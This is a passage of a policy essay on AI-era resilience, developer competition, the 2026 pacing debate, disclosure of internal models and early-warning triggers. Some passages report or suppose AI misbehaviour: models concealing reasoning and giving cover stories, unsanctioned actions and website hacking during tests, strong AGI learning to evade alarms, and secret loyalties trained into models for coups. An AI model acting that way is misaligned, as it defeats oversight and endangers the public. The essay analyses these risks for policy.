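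Stored data makes the timing condition stricter, because an attacker can copy a file today and break its encryption years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule. An organisation is already too late if

*years the data must stay secret + years the migration takes > years until someone can break the encryption*.

If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs four years to switch to new encryption, its current encryption must hold for at least 14 more years, because the switch can't protect copies that somebody has already taken.

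Organisations could at least start hurrying in December 2026 because the standards were already finished. NIST's eight years of work on them was a no-regret investment. Cryptographers did the work because of quantum computers, and it became urgent partly because of AI.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues more broadly in *AI #197* that AI will break things nobody had thought to list. The new encryption algorithms may be among them. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that is replacing its encryption anyway should therefore make the new algorithms easy to replace.

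### Biological defences

Biological attacks require more physical steps than cyberattacks, which gives defenders more places to stop them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that written instructions don't convey. Models that can answer questions during laboratory work will probably reduce the need for practical skill first, while materials and equipment should remain obstacles for longer.

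Defences that arrive late are also more useful in biology than in computing, because an open model that can help people make a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous until society builds other protection.

Screening DNA orders is the usual starting point for biological defence. Suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009, when they formed a consortium, but an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. A binding law with inspections might take about 15 months, if legislators don't keep changing it. In April 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. It took about a year to come into force, and in May 2025 a new executive order required officials to revise or replace it.

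The technical side can move faster. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools for designing proteins could produce dangerous sequences that screening software missed. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to fix most of the problem. Controls on materials can also build on existing law, since the United States already licenses laboratories that handle listed pathogens. Extending those rules to more equipment would take perhaps a year.

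Surveillance, such as sequencing sewage samples, lets people respond to an outbreak sooner, though it doesn't prevent one. If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak three weeks sooner means one eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. A laboratory can start testing for a known virus within weeks of deciding to. Recognising an unfamiliar one requires routinely sequencing all the genetic material in each sample, and a national network for that would probably take about two years to build.

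Vaccines are the slowest defence to reach people, because nobody can finish one before the pathogen is known. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. It took about two years from the genome's publication to fully vaccinate half of the world's population. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from genome to authorised vaccine to 100 days. That would save many lives, but infections that doubled every week would still grow about 20,000-fold in that time if nothing else slowed them.

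Protective equipment can cover that gap. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters work against almost any airborne pathogen, natural or engineered, and can be stored for years. At an assumed $30 each, respirators for 30 million essential workers would cost $900 million. If manufacturers need 18 months to produce and distribute them, they would need the order long before an outbreak is detected.

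If a closed model able to guide a novice through a biological attack first appears in a year, and open models follow 6.5 months later, defenders have 18.5 months to prepare. A screening law and a respirator stockpile would be ready in time if governments started on both immediately, though the respirators would have only half a month to spare. National sequencing would be about half a year late. However, nobody has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, and the lag may be shorter than it is in hacking.

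### What resilience can do against strong AGI

So far the attackers have been people, even when AI carried out most of the attack. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and other controls are invaluable while AI remains close to human level, but objects to relying on them once AI is well above that level. In the group's scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find better solutions.

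The group illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but an ordinary person can do nothing to stop Mossad. Ordinary security assumes that defenders' own tools, such as a spam filter, aren't plotting against them, that attackers rarely devote a state's resources to one victim, and that attackers can't overturn the legal system that protects the victim's rights. A hostile superintelligence could violate all of these assumptions. Spy agencies face opponents more like this, so they also work hard to make sure that their own agents aren't enemies, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

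Defences that stop nearly all attacks by humans could let through most attacks by strong AGI. In a simple model, an attack has to get past five independent barriers, such as a login check, a network monitor and a supplier's screening. A human group with a 50% chance of getting past each one would succeed 3% of the time, while strong AGI with a 95% chance would succeed 77% of the time.

The best reply is that dispersed defences still make an attack harder and give defenders more time. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to nonproliferation partly because it doesn't depend on a single chokepoint. If each of the five barriers also has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, defenders get at least one alarm 67% of the time, even when the attack would have succeeded. An alarm that leads someone to shut the system down could justify the whole investment.

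But strong AGI would study the alarms too. If it cut the chance of triggering an alarm at each barrier to 2%, defenders would get a warning only 10% of the time. The barriers also might not be independent, since thousands of organisations run the same software and one flaw can expose them all. AISI's report on Zero Energy describes models that formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. These models are well short of strong AGI but already show early signs of adapting to defences.

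Physical defences should hold up better than software. A respirator filters particles regardless of who designed the pathogen, and an AI system that needs DNA still has to obtain it from somewhere. Strong AGI might trick or pay people to help, but that would take time and leave traces. Software security depends on attackers not finding the remaining flaws, and AI is already very good at finding them. A government that takes seriously the prospect of transformative AI within a few years should therefore move some of its resilience budget from software to equipment, stockpiles and manual controls.

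None of these defences would stop a hostile AI that already ran much of the economy and the armed forces, because it would not need to break in. The AI Futures Project is right that alignment matters most in that case. But alignment research and respirator production hardly compete for the same people, so a government can pay for both.

### What to begin first

The defence times below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of them. The starting dates assume a lag of 6.5 months.

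| Defence | Defence time | Latest start, relative to the capability's first appearance | Value against strong AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposure to the internet, stronger logins, automatic updates | 2 months | 4.5 months after | Low, except for systems fully disconnected |
| Offline backups and practised recovery | 5 months | 1.5 months after | Moderate |
| Binding screening of DNA orders | 15 months | 8.5 months before | Moderate |
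| Respirators for essential workers | 18 months | 11.5 months before | High against airborne pathogens |
| National sequencing of sewage | 24 months | 17.5 months before | Moderate, if people can act on it |
| Vaccine factories kept ready | 36 months | 29.5 months before | Moderate |
| Post-quantum encryption | 48 months | 41.5 months before | Uncertain |
| Replacement of old control systems in utilities | 84 months | 77.5 months before | Low |

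The two quickest measures should start immediately, because AI-assisted attacks are already under way and these measures would stop many of them. They cost little and need few specialists. Work on the respirators and the screening law should also start now, because only then can they still be ready in time. Both are cheap enough to justify even if AI advances gradually, since there will be pandemics in that case too.

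Sewage sequencing and vaccine factories come next. They would probably miss the earliest danger in the fast future, but they would remain useful for as long as dangerous models stayed in circulation. The post-quantum migration is too slow to finish everywhere in time, so organisations should begin with data that must stay secret for decades and with the digital signatures that protect software updates. An attacker who could forge those signatures could use software updates, the fastest defence on the list, to spread malicious code.

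Replacing old control systems is worthwhile if AI develops gradually, but if timelines are short, it would take engineers away from more urgent defences. A water company that can't replace its controllers before 2033 can still disconnect them from the internet this month and teach its staff to operate the valves by hand.

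## Competition among developers and the number of actors to coordinate

Many of the AI defences that hospitals and utilities buy will run on models from a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor want more companies to build such models, partly through open release, though competition is one of their conditional policies. With only a few developers, a single flaw or one person's ambition can affect everyone. But having many developers gives each more reason to cut corners, and more of them would have to agree to a slowdown.

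### What many developers protect against

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A flaw in a widely used AI model could also affect many users at once. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use one model, which has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in any year. If they instead split equally among five models, each with an independent 5% chance, the average number of affected hospitals stays at 50 a year. The chance that all 1,000 are affected in the same year falls from 5% to about one in three million, but the chance that at least 200 are affected rises from 5% to 23%.

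That is a good trade if a total failure is much worse than five partial ones, as it would be if neighbouring hospitals could take each other's patients. But the five models may not be independent. Developers use similar methods and overlapping training data, and some train on the outputs of rival models. If half of each model's 5% chance of failure came from a cause they all share, the chance of total failure would still be about 2.5%. The number of companies therefore overstates the diversity of their models.

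Competition also limits what a supplier can demand. A hospital can more easily refuse a price rise or the removal of a safeguard if it has already tested another model it could switch to. Likewise, a defence ministry has little bargaining power over the only company that can run its systems.

### AI-enabled coups

The most serious argument for having several developers is that it makes power harder to seize. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what one person or a small group could do with AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. At present even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen in an established democracy.

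"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that other institutions then deploy, and those models could pass the loyalty on to successors they help build. Or a few people with exclusive access to AI abilities that nobody else can match could use them to gain power step by step until they can stage a coup.

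Having more developers helps most against the risk that one group has exclusive access to powerful AI, because rivals with comparable models could detect a plot and resist it. It helps less against a president who wants an obedient army, because the president needs only one willing supplier and a larger market may be more likely to contain one. Competition between companies also does not stop a chief executive from having access that the company's board and most of its staff lack.

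Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having sold a system with a hidden loyalty. An army that relies on one supplier faces a 5% risk. If it buys from three and requires two systems to agree before any action, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.7%. Requiring agreement is essential, because if each system could act alone, buying from three suppliers would raise the risk to 14%.

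Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about AI that doesn't exist. If AI develops gradually, governments would have decades to write rules for military AI. If it develops fast, the leading company could quickly pull further ahead of the next once AI does the research, and the people able to exploit that lead might be the first to notice it.

### A model of the race

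*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the opposite worry, in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn uniformly from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

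A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which makes winning worth about *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as *s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, so the most safety the leader can afford is

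*s* = *Δ* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader that is 0.2 ahead with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Adding teams increases the risk because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is *μ* / (*n* + 1), so when *μ* is 4, the lead falls from 1.33 with two teams to 0.36 with ten.

The risks below come from solving the model with *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5. The last column shows what happens if teams know only their own ability.

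| Teams | Risk if all abilities are public | Risk if each team knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 27% | 4% |
| 10 | 44% | 34% |

Extra teams don't always increase the danger. In the last column, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the best of five is probably more capable and doesn't know how close its rivals are. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* calls it surprising that information adds to the risk. Transparency rules could therefore speed up a race if they make companies publish how capable their unreleased models are, but should not if they only cover how carefully companies test them. Real developers follow one another's benchmark results closely, so they are probably nearer to the middle column.

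The model fits the AI industry poorly. It has one race with one winner, while companies release new systems every few months and can learn from accidents. The teams in the model also can't negotiate. Safety is treated purely as a disadvantage, but a commenter on LessWrong's *AI arms race* objects that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. Another commenter asks what a government regulator would change.

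The model's largest omission is misuse by the winner. Its ideal number of developers is one, because a single team would face no competition and choose full safety. But it counts a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI as a success, so it ignores the dangers that Davidson and colleagues fear. The model is useful for showing that a narrow lead encourages haste, but its percentages shouldn't guide policy.

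### Why short timelines sharpen the conflict

A long lead gives the leading developer time to be careful, but it also lets that developer dominate everyone else. If AI develops gradually, neither effect is urgent, because rivals have time to catch up before any lead becomes decisive. If strong AGI is two years away, a lead of several months could determine both how safely a company builds it and who controls it.

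The lead also limits how much a partial slowdown can achieve. If the leading companies are *L* months ahead of a developer that refuses to join, and they slow to a fraction *r* of their usual speed, the outsider catches up after *L* / (1 − *r*) months. With a six-month lead and progress at half speed, that takes a year, in which the leaders make six months' worth of progress and so gain six months. The time gained before the outsider catches up equals the lead, whatever the reduced speed.

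If the availability lag is a rough guide, the leading American companies are three to seven months ahead of the best open-weight developers, many of them Chinese. A joint slowdown by the leading companies could gain more time than that if the open-weight developers depend on copying them, since there would be less to copy. It would gain much less if one leading American company stayed out, because the leaders are often only weeks apart. Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead, but they would also increase the power of whoever holds it.

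### How "We Must Pace the Frontier" fared

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as the race model predicts.

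On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. By the calculation above, the American companies could not gain that much time without China.

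Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably.

Opposition came nearly as quickly. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and Beijing denounced the essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook". On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of what customers pay for. The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani,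 2026).

The legal worry is reasonable. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The AI companies can reply that publicly endorsing an essay isn't an agreement, but a binding schedule for training runs would be one.

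Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

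Many critics outside government were also suspicious of the companies' motives. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the American companies would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the proposal may be sincere but notes that a slower pace would also suit the leading companies strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Amodei's company is winning it.

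A company can profit from a slowdown that is needed, so these suspicions don't settle whether to slow down. They are, however, a strong argument against leaving the decision to the companies, which could choose a pace that suits their product plans without outsiders being able to distinguish that from caution. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but still propose a structure for safety talks.

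Amodei's plan has three steps, and progress has been slower on the steps that need more parties to agree.

| Step | Who has to agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | One company at a time | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Common standards and limits on speed | Every leading company in democratic countries, with government support | Public endorsements, but no common limit on speed |
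| Global coordination | The United States, China and others | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

Three months is too short to call the plan a failure, but it is a long time if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. So far, the companies have done the parts that put them at the least disadvantage to their rivals. Their White House accord on outside auditors is only voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

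Companies also have trouble agreeing on what to limit. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard pacing is, even before getting other developers to agree.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also argued that competition can improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The race model does omit this "race to the top", but the evidence for it is an interested party's account. Such competition probably works better for spreading practices that attract staff than for getting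 companies to give up months of progress.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November shows how much a larger group could agree on. The Dutch government's published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies the next day. According to both sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

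The companies promised to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This includes models that a company never releases, which approval rules would not cover. Signatories also agreed to work on a common evaluation framework and sharing alerts about serious incidents. But they set no limit on the pace of development and no shared threshold at which anyone must use the shutdown mechanism. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

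The agreement is a good resilience measure because shared alerts and working shutdown switches help in every future. It hasn't slowed AI development yet, and it couldn't slow it much without Google and China. The safety group CeSIA's criticism that the agreement lacks effective enforcement is fair, though stricter terms might have driven away some signatories.

### Policies that separate the two dangers

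Governments can avoid some of the drawbacks of having few or many developers. Some policies reduce concentration without adding another developer, and others reduce haste without making the leading developers more powerful.

| Policy | Effect on concentration | Effect on the race | Can it be reversed after the market changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition in applications | More choice of products, but not of models | Small | Yes, but failed companies rarely return |
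| Shared safety standards | May burden small developers | Reduces the reward for cutting corners | Yes, if a public body controls them |
| Limits on exclusive state access | Makes a coup harder | Small | Easy to repeal, hard to introduce late |
| Antitrust clearance for safety agreements | May protect the leaders | Makes a joint slowdown possible | The clearance can expire, but lost rivals stay lost |
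| Blocking mergers between developers | Preserves rivals | Keeps more companies to coordinate | Yes, by allowing the merger later |

Competition in applications means that many companies build medical, legal or security products on a few underlying models. A government can require model developers to sell access on equal terms and to let customers move their data to a rival. These rules limit what suppliers can demand from customers, but products built on the same model still share its flaws.

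Shared standards are the best response to the race among developers. In the model, a minimum safety level of 0.9 would cap the risk of disaster at 10% whether there were two teams or ten, if every team obeyed it. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed an industry body to test frontier models and that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. If the leading companies controlled that body, they could write tests that suit their own models. A $20 million testing bill would hardly affect a company that spends $50 billion a year, but it would take a fifth of a $100 million budget, so the standards should apply only above some level of capability.

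Limits on exclusive state access need to come early, because those who gain from it would have strong reasons to resist limits later, and perhaps the power to do so. A legislature could require that courts, auditors and its own committees have supervised use of any advanced model that the executive uses for strategy or security. Unlike an open release, this shared access can be reversed.

Antitrust clearance for developers to coordinate should be narrow and temporary. It could cover safety tests, incidents and the timing of the riskiest training runs, exclude prices and customers, and lapse after a year unless officials renew it. Any developer should be able to join on the same terms. Companies could race again as soon as the clearance expired, but a smaller developer that had run out of money during the slowdown wouldn't recover. A legal limit on the pace of development would be better,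 because it would also bind companies that refuse to sign and wouldn't depend on a private agreement among rivals.

Blocking a merger between AI developers is much faster than breaking up the merged company later. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025. If timelines are short, a similar case against an AI company would probably end after strong AGI had arrived. Blocking a merger also leaves the government free to approve the deal later, once it knows which scenario it faces.

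## Early warning and changing course in time

A government that delays a decision until it knows which future it faces needs a way to find out. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course, but they don't set out the steps. Officials would have to learn what the newest models can do, choose measurements that would show a change in the trend, and agree in advance who does what when it changes. They would also have to do this very reliably, since in the worked example of an irreversible step, waiting beat a permanent restriction only if the government recognised the fast future more than 93% of the time.

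### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it, but the strongest models may now stay inside the companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these stronger models safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

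Anthropic has described one such model, Model 2, which it has no plans to release but uses "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Yet Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calculates that a general index of capabilities put Model 2 only about a month ahead. An official who watched only that index would have missed most of the improvement in substituting for researchers, the ability that matters most for short timelines.

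This secrecy does limited harm in the gradual future, because outsiders soon get a comparable model and little has happened in the meantime. In the fast future, the company uses its hidden model to build the next one, so tests of public models describe a stage the company has already passed. Transparency and auditing therefore matter much more if timelines are short. The joint statement in Asterisk calls for information about capabilities, safety incidents and control techniques to reach the public quickly, whichever camp is right.

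Rules that apply only when a model is publicly released miss internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies write a system card before they start using a model internally, and give it to selected government bodies and the staff who use the model. A system card describes a model's abilities and safety tests, and usually accompanies its release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what reports on internal use should cover, including how the company uses the model and who oversees it. It suggests that companies could report some of this privately to regulators to protect commercial secrets.

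California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it will grow by almost 80% between summaries.

### How disclosure fails

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies power to check it. This is a sensible way to learn, provided the disclosures arrive in time and support the conclusions companies draw from them.

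Companies disclose some safety failures very late. Anthropic trains filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For 11 months, until April 2026, those filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, and the company disclosed this in August (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it searched its old records in response to OpenAI's troubles.

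Companies also choose what to measure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish useful figures on how much research AI does, but none on whether their staff still understand that research. Anthropic reported that by August Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work. Under Anthropic's definition of "led", a person supervises and approves the output, which someone can do without understanding it.

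Poor evidence is hard to spot when it supports a reassuring conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this judgement and found that the staff survey behind it was too small and poorly framed to show much. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated a key field. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's report alone would have reached the right conclusion for inadequate reasons, and similar reasoning could lead to a wrong conclusion next time.

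Most of these examples come from Anthropic partly because it publishes so much and lets outsiders review it. Mowshowitz, who criticises the August report at length, also credits the company for revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to. When disclosure is voluntary, the most open company attracts the most criticism, so a government that wants honest reports should require the same disclosures from every developer.

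### Auditors, insiders and officials

Auditors can check claims that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development process in ways that auditors can verify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how things work in practice. That is the right kind of access, but under short timelines auditors need to stay on site, because a single six-month audit would describe models the company no longer uses.

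Bodkin and colleagues suggest that such auditors pick a significant piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could, and a unit that failed repeatedly would lose the right to release anything. The proposal is untested, and a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its rivals. Researchers could also understand each piece of a system and still miss a danger in the whole. But the proposal ties a specific consequence to a specific finding, which few other audit proposals do.

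Employees often know about problems before any auditor does. Marks, an Anthropic researcher, resigned to warn the public about AI companies, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Mills's sources also took their worries to a reporter. A protected channel to government would give officials such warnings earlier and with technical detail that staff can't safely give a journalist. But whistleblower protection may become less effective as AI takes over research, because a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people to raise an alarm.

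Somebody in government has to understand all this material. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages. If five companies each published one that long every quarter, officials would have to read about 3,700 pages a year closely enough to notice a miscounted survey answer. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described by Tech Policy Press, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after a report of a serious incident. That would help if the department employed people who could tell which incidents were serious. A government can't train such people in the month it needs them, so it should hire them early. Their skills will be useful even if AI develops gradually.

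Narayanan and Kapoor point out that little research exists on how attackers actually use AI, and that the main public database of incidents relies on news reports, which are a biased sample. They also want policymakers to tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful. Governments have mostly neglected both points. A government that announced what evidence would change its policy would already have set the condition for a trigger, and would then need to decide what response should follow.

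### Choosing what to watch

The November 2025 joint statement said its authors were working together on metrics to tell their two futures apart in advance. Four kinds of indicator are available now.

| Indicator | How early it signals | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizons | Earliest, well before AI can run a research programme | Overstates progress on work that is hard to check, and misses unreleased models |
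| Measured research speed-up | While the acceleration is happening | Depends on companies' own data and staff surveys |
| Open-ended research tests | Late, perhaps months before full automation | Small samples, and automation may not need this ability |
| Real incidents | Unpredictably, and after the ability exists | Depends on someone noticing and reporting them |

Task horizons are the best early signal because they are public and updated frequently. But testers run out of sufficiently hard tasks. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured improvements in its models, so such indicators can fail when officials need them most.

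Research speed-up is closer to what officials want to know. Anthropic's warning level is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August the company judged that it hadn't reached this level, though with less confidence than before (SiliconANGLE). METR's October estimate was about double, with a plausible range extending above and below that. Whether Anthropic has reached its warning level therefore depends on how one handles the uncertainty and on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

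Simpler measures of speed-up are more misleading. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Anthropic's figure that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as two years earlier, which is far more than any estimate of how much its research has sped up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 better metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the research process. It recommends that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. Bodkin and colleagues reply that such figures lag behind events, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its own published metrics would make it slow down.

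Open-ended tests are harder to pass through narrow training. In one such test, the CRUX exercise, reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. If agents started to write good papers, one of the best arguments against the fast future would no longer hold, but officials might have little time left to respond. As Kapoor and colleagues repeat the tests, officials should therefore watch for a rise in the grades, say from 2 to 3 out of 6, rather than wait for a paper to be accepted.

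Incidents persuade people more than graphs do. A source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face began a broader change in how AI companies think about safety (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). The same article says AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. But such a count can rise because testers looked harder, or fall because models got better at hiding what they do. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or give a cover story.

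Because each indicator has different faults, a combination works better than any one of them. Suppose each of the four has a 70% chance of signalling the fast future in time and a 20% chance of a false alarm in any year. If officials act as soon as one indicator signals, they detect the fast future in time 99% of the time but have a false alarm in 59% of years. If they wait for two, they detect it 92% of the time and have a false alarm in 18% of years. Waiting for two therefore gives better detection and fewer false alarms than a single indicator, although 92% is still slightly below what the earlier example required. The real figures would be less favourable, because the four indicators partly measure the same models and could all be wrong together.

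### If-then commitments and the Thames

An early warning indicator is useful only if somebody has to act on it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes one approach. A developer or government promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to protect the weights against theft before going any further. People who doubt that the capability will arrive soon can accept the promise because they don't expect to have to act on it soon.

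Water engineers have a more developed version. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues ask planners to work out the conditions under which each measure would stop working. Planners then map which measures could follow, choose early measures that keep good later options open, and specify which observations should trigger a switch.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan applies similar ideas to London's flood defences. The Environment Agency, which published the plan in 2012, maintains the existing walls and barrier while tracking ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the defences. After the first full review, in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan calls for a decision by 2040 on how to replace the barrier, so that the replacement can be working by 2070. The agency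 can therefore delay paying for a new barrier and still have time to build one.

The Thames also shows why an indicator needs interpretation. Operators closed the barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier season. Most of the closures were a response to heavy river flow after rain, but someone looking only at the count could mistake it for a sign of a sudden rise in the sea.

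AI policy can use the same method as London's planners, but it needs a much shorter timetable. Reacting ten years late in London would mean dealing with a sea a few centimetres higher, while reacting one year late in AI policy would, at METR's current doubling time, mean dealing with models that handle tasks ten times as long.

### Where to put the threshold

The danger level is the wrong place for a trigger, because the response takes time. If an indicator doubles at a steady rate, the trigger has to be at this fraction of the danger level:

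*trigger ÷ danger level = 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)*

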